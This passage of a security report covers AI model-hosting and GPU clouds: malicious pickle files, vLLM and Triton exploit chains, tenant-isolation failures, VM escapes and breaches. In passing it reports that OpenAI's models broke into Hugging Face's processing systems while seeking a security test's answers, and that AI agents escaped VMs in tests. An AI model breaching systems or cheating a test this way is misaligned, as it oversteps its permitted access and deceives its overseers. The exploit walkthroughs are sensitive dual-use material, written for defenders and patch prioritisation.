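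Pickle is still in use, however. *DITTO* (2026) examined recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 10,125 files that might contain pickle data. Hugging Face's scanner had returned valid pickle results for 8,859 of them, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A service that accepted only "safe" files would therefore have rejected about a third of the 8,859, although most of the rejected files are probably harmless.

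Scanners can also miss hostile files. *PickleBall* (2025) built two models with hidden malicious code that got past two leading scanners. It also found that people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version beside it, which makes download counts hard to interpret. *PickleFuzzer* cites a rise from 500 million to 2.1 billion monthly downloads for repositories with pickle models over the two years to March 2025, but some of those users may have loaded only the safetensors version.

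The software that loads models needs patches too. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) described a flaw in a widely used library of vision models. Opening a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, could run code with the rights of the program loading it. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixed the flaw.

Uploaded datasets can run code too. An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software, a loader that could run code supplied from elsewhere and a configuration template that could contain commands. The intruder ran code on a processing worker and then gained control of the node hosting that worker. Hugging Face initially knew only that an AI agent system was responsible.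 Nanos and colleagues recount that OpenAI later said its own models had done it while looking for the answers to a security test.

A service is type E only if none of its software executes anything from the customer's files, including the programs that convert, preview or test them. An operator can't rely on the upload form to determine this. Accepting model weights only as safetensors helps, but the operator must also refuse any custom code that comes with them.

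### Attacks that arrive in a request

A true type E service can still have request-delivered flaws, which an attacker triggers by sending data to the running service. The vulnerable program is usually inside the operator's own image, so the operator fixes it by building and deploying a new image, often without changing the host. Internet exposure matters a great deal for these flaws because it determines who can send the data.

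Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of three such flaws, which NVIDIA announced on 4 August 2025. Triton is a server that runs models from many AI frameworks. Its Python component exchanges data with a helper program through shared memory, an area that both programs can read and write. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton returns an error message that includes the private name of this memory area.
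2. Triton lets customers name a memory area of their own for faster transfers. The attacker gives the private name instead, and Triton does not check who owns it. The attacker can now read and change the component's internal data with ordinary requests.
3. By corrupting that data, the attacker can take control of the server.

None of this requires a password. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) describes a flaw in how Triton handles these internal messages, which attackers can combine with other flaws to run code as root. Wiz says version 25.07 fixes the chain of flaws it reported.

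In 2026 a flaw in vLLM, a popular server for language models, showed how pictures and video can carry an attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains the two parts of the flaw, CVE-2026-22778. First, the attacker sends a broken picture, and vLLM replies with an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and this leak cuts the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8.

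The attacker then sends the address of a hostile video, which vLLM downloads and decodes. Video often stores brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and height, so a colour buffer is a quarter the size of the brightness buffer. The hostile file makes the decoder write the brightness data into a colour buffer. For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, the decoder writes 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, and the extra 7,200 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. With the right contents, the overflow replaces the address of a function the decoder calls later, and the server runs the attacker's command.

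Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates this flaw critical (9.8 out of 10) and offers no stopgap that meets Red Hat's standards. vLLM does not require an API key by default, and setting one does not fully help, since OSV notes that one route lets the attack run before vLLM checks the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* lists versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as vulnerable. Servers that do not offer a video model are safe from this attack, so an operator can narrow the list of urgent machines by checking which models each one serves.

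A server without a public address may still be exposed. If a public website passes its users' videos to a vLLM server on a private network, a hostile file still reaches the decoder. The operator has to trace where the data comes from as well as which machines accept connections. Similar flaws tend to recur. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a later one in which vLLM's code for a particular model fetched any web address or local file that a user named. Developers had fixed the same kind of mistake, covered in three earlier advisories, but had missed this part of the code.

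An attacker who gets in through a request or a model file can use NVIDIAScape only if they can also start a new container from their own image. They may still be able to exploit flaws in the kernel or GPU driver. A type E operator can therefore treat the NVIDIAScape fix as less urgent than a GPU cloud would, but an unpatched model server could give strangers the access they need to exploit the driver.

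## How much danger does sharing machines between customers add?

Sharing machines can turn an attack on one customer into an attack on many. If a hostile image escapes onto a host that only the attacker rents, the attacker gains control of that machine and access to any secrets the provider keeps there. On a shared host, the same escape also exposes every other customer whose containers run on it. Customers often share other systems too, and some of those put far more people at risk.

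### What customers share

| What tenants share | What an attacker may reach after one escape |
|---|---|
| A host | The files, memory and secrets of every other container on it |
| A cluster's control software | Every container in the cluster, on any node |
| A network | Other tenants' machines, and any unencrypted traffic that passes within reach |
| Storage | Other tenants' volumes, if the storage servers don't check who is asking |
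| Monitoring | The logs and usage figures of every tenant the system covers |
| A machine, one after another | Data the last tenant left behind, and the next tenant's work if the attacker's changes survive |

The number of customers on a host roughly limits the damage an attacker can do from that host alone. A host with eight GPUs might serve eight customers at once, or more if the provider divides each GPU between several customers.

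Control software has no such limit. In a Kubernetes cluster, it tracks every container and decides where each one runs. Its central part, the API server, can pass commands to any node. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks took over a Microsoft API server in 2021 while testing Azure Container Instances, a service that ran each customer's containers on a separate VM. The researchers escaped their container through a flaw that had been public since 2019, because Microsoft was using a version of runC from October 2016.

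The researchers were then alone on their VM, as Microsoft intended. But whenever a customer asked to run a command in a container, a Microsoft service sent the request to that customer's node with a token that let its holder run commands in any container in the cluster. The researchers made such a request, caught the token and used it to control the API server. The cluster they examined had about 120 nodes and around 100 customer pods (groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together). Microsoft fixed the problem, and Unit 42 knew of no real attack.

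Customers can also share a machine at different times. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that a flaw in its container service could expose data that earlier workloads had left on disk. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026), the data came from other customers' deleted containers on shared servers. An operator who counts only a host's current customers can therefore underestimate how many people a flaw affects.

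### Replicate's shared queue

An attacker may not need to escape the container. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate that Wiz reported in January 2024. Replicate's customers use a tool called Cog to package a model as a container image, then upload it. Wiz uploaded a malicious image and got root inside its own container, but that container had no special privileges on the host and no credentials for the Kubernetes cluster.

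It did share a network connection with a neighbouring container, as containers in the same pod normally do. The neighbour belonged to Replicate and carried requests between the model and the rest of the service. The attack went as follows:

1. Wiz's container had two network capabilities, NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN, that let it read the neighbour's traffic. The traffic was unencrypted and went to Redis, a database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests and results.
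2. Redis required a password, which Wiz did not have. The researchers instead inserted their own commands into the connection that the neighbour had already logged in to.
3. Those commands took a request out of the queue, changed the web address that would receive updates about it, and put it back. Wiz's server then received both the customer's input and the model's output, and could change the output.

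The "customer" in this test was another account that Wiz owned. Wiz concluded that a real attacker could have reached the prompts and results of all of Replicate's customers. No update to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit or runC would have helped, because the attack did not involve the host.

*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, gives Replicate's account of its response. The company removed the two network capabilities from all model containers less than 24 hours after speaking with Wiz, which was enough to stop the attack. By 20 February it had also encrypted all internal traffic from the models' pods. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

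Replicate also admits in the post that it misjudged the priority of encrypting this traffic. It knew the encryption was necessary, but believed that its containers' network isolation gave it more time. Nobody had noticed that the model and its neighbour shared a network. Operators often postpone a fix because another barrier seems to make it less urgent, and they should test that barrier before relying on it.

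Wiz later reached the same queue by a different route. Ben Sasson and Riancho used CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit flaw that mounts the host's files inside a container, to escape onto a Replicate node, where they found the password for Redis. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they used the same flaw to get credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. In both cases the escape affected one machine, but the credentials they found there gave access to systems that served many customers.

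### SemiAnalysis's tests

The most detailed recent evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, its testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. Most of the providers were "neoclouds", newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.

Nanos and colleagues had planned to check only whether software was up to date, as in earlier years, but ended up offering providers free full security audits. They looked for known flaws rather than new ones, relying on their knowledge of the systems, public descriptions of flaws (some over three years old) and AI models. Usually they only had to compare a version number with the oldest safe version or check a setting. They wrote working attacks to demonstrate some flaws, mostly by hand or with open-weight models because the leading closed models often refused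 to help.

The testers told every provider what they had found, explained how to reproduce and fix it, and set a 90-day deadline. No deadline expired. Before publishing, they tested each fix or received written confirmation of it, though written confirmation is weaker evidence than a test. When providers were slow, silent or hostile, the testers told those companies' customers and investors.

These tests show that serious failures occur at working providers, but not how common they are. The 25 providers had all given SemiAnalysis a cluster to rate, so they are not a random sample. They are also a small part of the market. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counts 323 providers. The results could be biased in either direction. A provider hoping for a good rating might prepare its test cluster more carefully than usual, but one provider blamed a missing security key on the rush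 to hand over the machines.

The August article also gives no count of the providers with each flaw. Apart from version checks that mention CoreWeave and Azure, it does not name the providers that failed, so their customers can't find out whether they were at risk. SemiAnalysis sells research and consulting on this market, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need its ratings.

A customer has made a similar complaint. Prior (2026) reports in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one he would trust with customers' work. Wendell wrote that some "top" providers "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". This is one executive's impression, but he was choosing a supplier and was not selling ratings.

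#### NVIDIAScape a year later

Nanos and colleagues tested for NVIDIAScape, the flaw in which a root program on the host loads a library from the image. Their test image contained a library that left a marker and recorded which user and process loaded it, and a small program that looked for the marker when the container started. At multiple providers, the library ran as root on the host, roughly a year after NVIDIA published the fix.

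The testers stopped at the VM. They also claim breakouts from VMs in their summary of the whole project, but they describe none in their account of NVIDIAScape. The danger to other customers therefore depended on whether the provider ran their containers on the same VM.

#### Running code as another customer

The worst design in the tests was the shared Kubernetes cluster where all the software was more than two years out of date. The provider used vCluster, which gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster inside a larger one. From their own tenant, the testers could see details of the physical machines and the names of other tenants' namespaces (the groups Kubernetes divides work into). The provider also moved machines between customers without reinstalling them.

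Two mistakes made matters worse. The cluster did not properly enforce a rule that blocks network traffic not explicitly allowed, and the kubelet on every node was reachable from the public internet. Nanos and colleagues identified three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's environment. They took an afternoon to build an attack using one of them, and the provider set up a second tenant so they could demonstrate it without affecting a real customer.

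One of the other customers on the cluster was the company, mentioned earlier, that sells access to open models. An attacker there could have read its users' requests and perhaps changed the answers. Changed answers are especially dangerous for people who use coding agents, because some agents run whatever commands the model returns without asking the user. A weakness at a cloud provider could then give an attacker control of a developer's computer, even if the developer had never heard of that provider.

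The company behind vCluster replied in September with *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which says the provider had ignored vCluster's documentation. The provider used Shared Nodes, a mode that gives each tenant its own control software but runs everyone's containers on the same nodes. vCluster considers this acceptable within one company but tells anyone who needs strong separation to use Private Nodes, which gives each tenant its own machines. Nanos and colleagues agree that the provider went against the documentation.

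The reply is fair but omits some history. vCluster made Private Nodes generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it probably built the cluster before that option existed. vCluster also acknowledges that it originally designed the product for large companies' internal use, and that CoreWeave, which once used it with shared nodes, had to build its own Kubernetes service over several years. Still, the provider had most of a year to switch and apparently wasn't installing updates at all. vCluster also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that automates the setup of separate machines.

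#### A monitoring key for every tenant

One provider gave its customers Grafana dashboards, which draw charts from a database called Prometheus. The testers' dashboard showed their own four nodes and, by mistake, a machine belonging to someone else. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. Anyone who used the key to query the database directly could get the data that the dashboard hid.

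The testers got the data without an escape. It covered AI research institutions, banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency, and included GPU use, project and pod names, request counts for vLLM servers, and firewall measurements. Nanos and colleagues describe mostly information about customers' work, and do not report reading customers' models or prompts. The information would still help an attacker choose a target, and it revealed some machines whose web login page may have had a known flaw.

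#### Networks between GPU servers

Large AI jobs run across many servers, often connected by InfiniBand, a fast type of network. InfiniBand uses partition keys to separate customers. Machines that hold the same key can communicate with one another, and a default key covers the whole network unless the provider removes it.

At one provider, the customer's cluster had its own partition key, but the default key still worked. With a standard diagnostic tool, the testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change another key that protects the network's records. This finding probably predates the April to July tests. In April 2026, a provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis to remove a published sentence, based on a November 2025 test, about visible endpoints. The team said engineers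 had fixed the keys by the end of 2025.

On a second cluster, the testers' four nodes belonged to both a private partition and the default one. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network but could not get their own four to answer one another's InfiniBand test messages. The provider had rushed to deliver this cluster, so it may have been worse than what paying customers received. In both cases the testers saw the names of machines, which is far less access than reading the data on them.

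#### The computer inside the network card

Many GPU servers have an NVIDIA BlueField card, a network card that contains a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use that computer to run firewalls and keep customers' traffic apart, so customers shouldn't be able to reach it. By default, however, the host machine's administrator has privileged access to it. In a GPU cloud, the administrator is often the customer, because many providers rent out whole machines with root access. An attacker who escaped a container on such a machine would have the same access.

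Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers but found at least one host where the management link to the card, called RShim, was open. They don't report an attack through it. An open link is still dangerous because a host can use it to install a new operating system on the card, as NVIDIA's own instructions describe. An attacker who did this could interfere with the rules that separate customers. Reinstalling the host would not remove the attacker's changes, because the card stores its software separately, so the next customer would receive a compromised machine.

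### Break-ins in autumn 2026

Researchers carried out all of the attacks above, but criminals have also broken into shared platforms. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that neoclouds and companies that run models for others are becoming targets. Three incidents from October show how the damage can spread:

- Railway hosts customers' applications. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, say that an intruder combined several exploits, moved between internal systems and decrypted stored settings for at most 1.85% of customer workspaces. That small share still comes to about 100,000 workspaces. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours after the first exploit.
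- Northflank runs customers' containers. On 30 October Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) told all users to assume that someone had decrypted their environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. Its engineers had deployed a first network fix within 20 minutes of the alert, but several users confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.
- Fireworks runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted some of its development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run a program of their own, which exposed more customer data.

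These incidents show that intruders look for whatever connects one customer to the next. An operator can't estimate from them how often attackers use container escapes, because an intruder can enter a platform in many other ways. The Fireworks case also resembles the shared cluster in SemiAnalysis's tests, because a customer's safety depended on a provider further down the chain.

### What a patch can fix

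Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as one known flaw or one wrong setting, immediately exposes other tenants. A patch fixes the mistake but doesn't change the design. Some of the problems they found need only a change of settings, which is often quicker than patching or redesigning.

| Problem | Quick fix | What needs a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIAScape on a host with several tenants' containers | Install a fixed toolkit | Tenants still share a kernel, so the next escape flaw exposes them again |
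| Shared Kubernetes cluster with old software | Update it, block traffic between tenants and close the kubelets to the internet | Tenants still share nodes and some control software |
| Monitoring key that reads everything | Replace it with a key limited to one tenant | The database must check who may read each record |
| Wrong InfiniBand keys | Delete the default key and set the others correctly | Nothing, if the provider checks the keys on every new cluster |
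| Open link to the network card | Switch the card to the mode that does not trust the host | The provider must also reinstall the card's software between customers |

Patches remain essential because they are the only quick defence against a flaw that attackers already understand. But only a handful of the providers in the tests tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patched once a month or less often. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to join NVIDIA's embargo programme, which tells members about flaws before the public announcement so that they can prepare.

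An operator whose customers share hosts will face the same emergency with every new container escape flaw. Giving each customer separate machines would leave these flaws in place but make them less urgent, because an attacker who escaped a container would no longer be on a machine with other customers' data.

Separating customers on the network plausibly limits how much of a cluster an attack affects, since an attacker who can't contact other machines has to find another way to reach them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* estimates that a serious incident affects about 72% of a cluster on an undivided network and about 4% when the network switches keep customers apart. These figures are too weak to use in a ranking because they come from Hedgehog's own model, and Hedgehog sells software for dividing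 networks.

Redesigns are slow, so operators usually have to patch the old design while they build the new one. Until then, an operator can set Kubernetes to keep different customers' containers on separate nodes, though this leaves some GPUs idle. This is weaker than Private Nodes because the customers still share a cluster, and a change in the placement rules can put their containers on the same node again. The operator also has to reinstall each machine before another customer uses it, which the provider with the two-year-old software did not do.

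## Does a virtual machine around each container make a fix less urgent?

Running each customer's containers in a separate VM usually makes a container escape less urgent to fix. If the vulnerable software runs inside the VM, the attacker escapes into a machine that holds nobody else's work and needs a second flaw to reach other customers. But if it runs on the physical machine underneath, the VM may not help at all.

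Engineers call a VM and everything in it the guest. The physical host, in what follows, is the machine that runs the VMs.

### Five barriers

| Barrier | What hostile code can still reach | What GPU access adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, and the software that prepares containers | The GPU driver in that same kernel | Almost nothing |
| Filtered kernel interface (gVisor) | gVisor itself, and a limited part of the host's kernel | The part of the driver that gVisor lets requests through to | Slower file and network access, and some programs fail |
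| Small VM for each container (Kata, Firecracker) | The guest's kernel, the hypervisor, and the code on the physical host that carries the VM's traffic | Usually a whole GPU, as in the next row | Some memory and start-up time for each container |
| Full VM with its own GPU | The same, with more simulated devices to attack | The GPU's hardware and firmware, while the driver stays in the guest | Nobody else can use the GPU when it is idle |
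| Dedicated machine | The whole machine, the network and the provider's control systems | Nothing belonging to another current customer on that machine | The customer pays for every GPU in the machine |

With ordinary containers, one kernel flaw can expose every tenant on the host. E2B, which sells sandboxes for untrusted code, describes one such flaw, Copy Fail, in the part of Linux that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. E2B suggests that customers of container-based services ask whether one tenant could have written into another's page cache, the copy of file contents that the kernel keeps in memory. The question is fair because containers on a host share that cache, though E2B has an obvious interest in raising it.

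The GPU driver adds to the danger because it takes commands through device files, and ordinary accounts can use most of these commands, according to the security company Quarkslab. Quarkslab found two bugs in the driver and showed that an unprivileged program could use them to read and write kernel memory. A container with a GPU needs access to such device files, so running its program as an ordinary user would not reliably stop this kind of attack.

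gVisor's extra layer is a substitute kernel that answers most of the program's requests itself and passes few on to the host. It can't do this for the GPU, because only the real driver can operate the chip, so it checks GPU requests against a list and forwards the permitted ones. A flaw in the permitted part of the driver stays within reach. Each gVisor release also supports only certain driver versions, so an operator may have to update gVisor before installing a patched driver.

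gVisor has another gap that matters for the toolkit. It filters what a program does after it starts, whereas the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does much of its work on the host beforehand. That explains how Wiz could mount the host's files inside a gVisor container.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts each Kubernetes pod in a small VM. Amazon's Firecracker runs very small VMs. Its developers say each VM adds about 125 milliseconds of start-up time and less than 5 MB of memory. Firecracker gives the guest only a few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack.

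Firecracker also has a second layer of isolation. A helper program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process on the physical host and drops its root rights before the VM starts (antiTree, 2026, *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*). An attacker who broke out of the VM into that process would still be confined, with only an ordinary user's rights. But the jailer has had a flaw much like the one in NVIDIA's toolkit. On 64-bit ARM machines, it wrote a file as root and then changed the file's owner, without checking for a symbolic link at either step.

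Amazon did not design Firecracker for GPU work, so GPU services generally use a larger hypervisor, with or without Kata. The hypervisor assigns one or more whole GPUs to the VM, and hardware in the server stops those GPUs from reading or writing memory outside the VM. The driver runs inside the guest, and so does the toolkit if the guest starts the containers. An attacker who exploits either one gains control of the guest's kernel but still has to escape the VM.

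Putting each container in a virtual machine makes the physical host harder to patch. An operator can often move a running VM to another machine before restarting the host. If the VM has its own GPU, the operator usually can't move it and has to stop the job.

Some providers divide one GPU between several VMs instead. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, part of the software for this, runs on the physical host and handles requests from every guest, so NVIDIA's code is again outside the VMs' isolation. GCVE (2025) lists a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23284, in which a malicious guest could overflow a buffer and might run its own code. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* covers another, CVE-2025-33220, through which a guest could compromise the hypervisor. An operator that shares GPUs this way should patch the Virtual GPU Manager as urgently as a public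 GPU service patches its toolkit, because any customer can supply hostile code in both cases.

A customer on a dedicated machine has no neighbours. If the customer already has root, NVIDIAScape gives them no new power over the machine. Dedicated machines still have their usual risks, such as an open link to the network card or a provider that passes the machine on without reinstalling it.

### The case for waiting

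The provider tests support patching later when each container runs in a VM, since NVIDIAScape gave the testers root only on a VM. Nobody knows whether a determined attacker could have escaped those VMs.

Wiz argues that containers are not a strong barrier and that services should "assume a vulnerability" and add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. This implies that a service with a VM around each customer can survive a container escape that would be a disaster for a service without one. But this is design advice, and it doesn't include how many days a patch can wait.

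Vercel, a cloud company, runs each Sandbox customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker VM. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel treats only the VM as the security boundary. Vercel assumes that the customer has root in the container and full control of the VM's kernel, so a container escape would give an attacker only the access Vercel had already planned for. Vercel also enforces its network rules outside the VM, where the customer's code can't switch them off.

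The fix is often easy to apply when each container runs in its own VM. An operator can start new jobs in VMs built from an updated template and let the old ones finish, which disrupts customers much less than emptying a shared host. The operator may therefore gain little by waiting, even when the danger is low enough to justify it.

### PwnEscape

On 18 August 2026, Vercel invited researchers to test its barrier by trying to break out of Sandbox, and set aside $1 million for rewards. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* lists the targets, which included reaching the physical host and reaching or crashing another tenant's sandbox. The highest reward for one report was $50,000, for reading or changing another tenant's data. Vercel let researchers bring their own container images and paid only for breaks they could demonstrate.

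Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the beginnings of an escape within three days. *PwnEscape* explains that the flaw (CVE-2026-99999) was in the physical host's Linux networking code, which has to handle packets from guests, rather than in the hypervisor.

A packet carries a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage. Linux can postpone calculating it, and until then the kernel stores the position in the packet where the result will be written. Yibelo found that a guest could influence this position. The guest pointed it at the packet's header, which holds the addresses, and so made the physical host's kernel overwrite header fields that it had already checked.

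Yibelo got three results from this, but only one of them on Vercel's live service. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates them:

- On Vercel's live service, each packet could carry back about 32 bytes of the physical host's memory, for as long as the guest kept sending. At an assumed 10,000 packets a second, that would come to more than a gigabyte an hour.
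- On the researcher's own machines, two packets could crash a host and every sandbox on it.
- Also on his own machines, he gained administrator control of a host.

In its report on the challenge, Vercel confirmed the memory leak but said no entrant had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. As of mid-October, nobody had reported a real attack.

The full escape has since been better documented. In *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo describes how he used access to the physical host's memory to find the Firecracker process, take over one of its threads, and run code as root on the host. The jailer should have confined that process, but it presumably gave little protection because the kernel enforces the jailer's limits, and Yibelo was already changing kernel memory.

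The challenge ran for two weeks with a large prize fund and produced one critical finding, which suggests that such escapes are still rare. But $50,000 is not much for a flaw that could affect most large clouds, so some people may not have reported the flaws they found. Yibelo also used a commercial AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, and others can do the same. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents exploited kernel flaws to escape VMs, and Firecracker only partly contained them.

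When Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the finding on 3 October, he called it a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs VMs, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). But the fix went into the networking code, so operators could easily have watched for the wrong update. The fix adds a check in five places, and The Hacker News describes it as deliberately partial, so operators may have to update their physical hosts again.

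### The NHN Cloud breach

A researcher developed PwnEscape, but a real intruder got into a container and later into hypervisors at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. The company runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud recorded the first intrusion attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November 2026 and disclosed the breach on 6 December.

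The table draws on accounts of the company's notice in KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) and Faisal's article.

| | What NHN Cloud has confirmed | What it has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | The intruder used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into a container | Which flaws and driver versions, and what access the intruder had beforehand |
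| Spread | Investigators found malware on hypervisors and a compromised management tool | How the intruder got from the container to the hypervisors |
| Customers | Some customers' VMs on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses | How many customers this affected |
| Data | The intruder could see the content of services on those VMs | How much data the intruder took |

At first the company had not confirmed any leak of personal data. It was still warning affected customers one by one, according to a 7 December report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026). Two days later, 차 (2026) reported in *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* that the breach had led to a large leak of personal data at NHN Payco, a payments company in the same group.

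The flaws could be recent. ThreatRoundup points to five serious driver flaws that NVIDIA published on 30 September, but notes that nobody has tied them to the breach. If the intruder used one of them, the fix had been available for 60 days before the first attempt.

The company's description of how the intruder got in is also odd. A driver flaw normally helps someone who can already run code on the machine get out of a container, not into one. The notice may be imprecise, or the intruder may have started as a customer or with a stolen account.

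The missing step between the container and the hypervisors matters most for patching. At least three routes are possible:

1. The container shared a kernel with the hypervisor. A driver flaw would then have given the intruder the physical host directly, with no VM in the way.
2. The container was in a VM, and the intruder broke out through software on the physical host, such as the Virtual GPU Manager.
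3. The intruder escaped onto an ordinary node, found credentials there, and used the management tool to install malware on the hypervisors.

Only the second route would mean the VM had failed as a barrier. NHN Cloud's response fits the third route a little better, because the company disabled the management tool's programming interface and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. But a careful company would probably do both after any breach of this size.

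The breach is therefore weak evidence that attackers can escape VMs through GPU drivers, but much stronger evidence that an attack starting in a container can harm customers in VMs. If the intruder took the third route, they bypassed the VMs, which all worked as designed.

### When a fix can wait

A VM justifies a later place in the queue if all of these are true:

- The vulnerable software runs inside the VM. For NVIDIAScape, this means that the toolkit is in the guest and not on the physical host.
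- One customer has the VM to itself, and the operator deletes it afterwards.
- The VM has whole GPUs, or the operator has fully patched the software that divides them.
- Nothing in the VM can reach the systems that manage the hypervisors.
- The physical host's kernel and hypervisor have no known escape flaw.

Even then, the VM protects only other customers. A customer who runs a poisoned public image can still lose everything in their own VM, so a company that keeps all its research in one large VM on an internal cluster gains very little protection.

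Once a flaw that lets a guest read or control the physical host is published, the virtual machine is no longer a reason to delay container fixes on hosts that still have that flaw. An attacker who escapes a container may then be able to use the published flaw to reach the host. PwnEscape created this situation for operators whose kernels were vulnerable, although some probably had a head start because Vercel notified other affected providers and helped coordinate the fixes. The NHN Cloud breach is harder to act on because there is no CVE to check, but an operator whose customers share GPU hosts could reasonably bring the September driver updates forward without waiting for the details.

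Once the VMs no longer make a fix less urgent, the physical host is more important to patch than the toolkit inside the guests, because one host update restores the barrier around every VM on the machine. Patching the host is slower, though, where GPU jobs have to stop first. In the meantime, operators can update the toolkit, which makes it harder for a hostile image to take over a guest and attack the host from there. The toolkit update won't hinder attacks by customers who already have root in their own VMs.

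## How do privileges and stored secrets change the damage?

Privileges affect how easily hostile code can escape its container and what it can do on the host afterwards. The secrets it finds there can matter even more, because a working password or key gives access to systems that have no known flaw. So two hosts with the same vulnerable toolkit can differ greatly in how urgently they need the fix.

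### Rights inside a container

Linux identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0. A container's root is normally number 0 on the host too. If a host folder is shared with the container, the container's root can usually change files there that belong to the host's root. User namespaces prevent this by translating the numbers, so that root in the container might be account 100,000 on the host.

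Docker gives a container 14 of Linux's roughly 40 capabilities by default. The others include NET_ADMIN, which allows changes to network settings, and SYS_ADMIN. Wiz used NET_ADMIN and one other capability to read a neighbouring container's traffic at Replicate. SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations, including mounting file systems, that a container with it can often take over the host.

A privileged container gets every Linux capability and access to all of the host's devices, without the filters that Docker normally applies. Its root user can mount the host's disk and edit any file on it, so hostile code in the container can take over the machine without exploiting a flaw. Operators still have good reasons to run some privileged containers, because storage drivers, network software and NVIDIA's driver containers all have to change the host.

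A mounted host folder can be just as dangerous, depending on what is in it. A folder of training data exposes only that data. The kubelet's working folder contains access tokens for the pods on that node, and a folder containing Docker's socket gives an attacker root on the host. Mounting a folder as read-only stops an attacker from changing the files but not from copying the secrets in them.

Kubernetes can refuse pods that ask for too much. Its Pod Security Standards define three levels:

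- **Privileged** allows everything.
- **Baseline** refuses privileged containers, mounted host folders, use of the host's network, and any added capability outside a short list. NET_ADMIN is not on that list.
- **Restricted** also makes programs run as an ordinary user with almost no capabilities, and requires a filter on the requests they send to the kernel.

An administrator chooses a level for each Kubernetes namespace. (Kubernetes namespaces are unrelated to Linux namespaces.) The cluster then rejects new pods that break that level's rules, but it does not stop pods that are already running. A standard new cluster enforces nothing until someone chooses a level.

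A GPU service should be able to enforce Baseline with little disruption, because Kubernetes gives containers their GPUs without mounting a host folder. Restricted is harder to adopt because it forbids running as root, which many public AI images expect to do. A service that promises to run any image would have to turn some customers away. The operator's own storage and driver containers would break the rules of both levels, so administrators usually exempt the namespaces where those containers run. Anyone who can create pods in an exempt namespace can therefore create privileged pods.

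### Limits that help and limits that don't

The Pod Security Standards cover what a pod requests and what its program may do while running, but not the host software that prepares the container. An image that exploits NVIDIAScape can therefore pass even the Restricted level.

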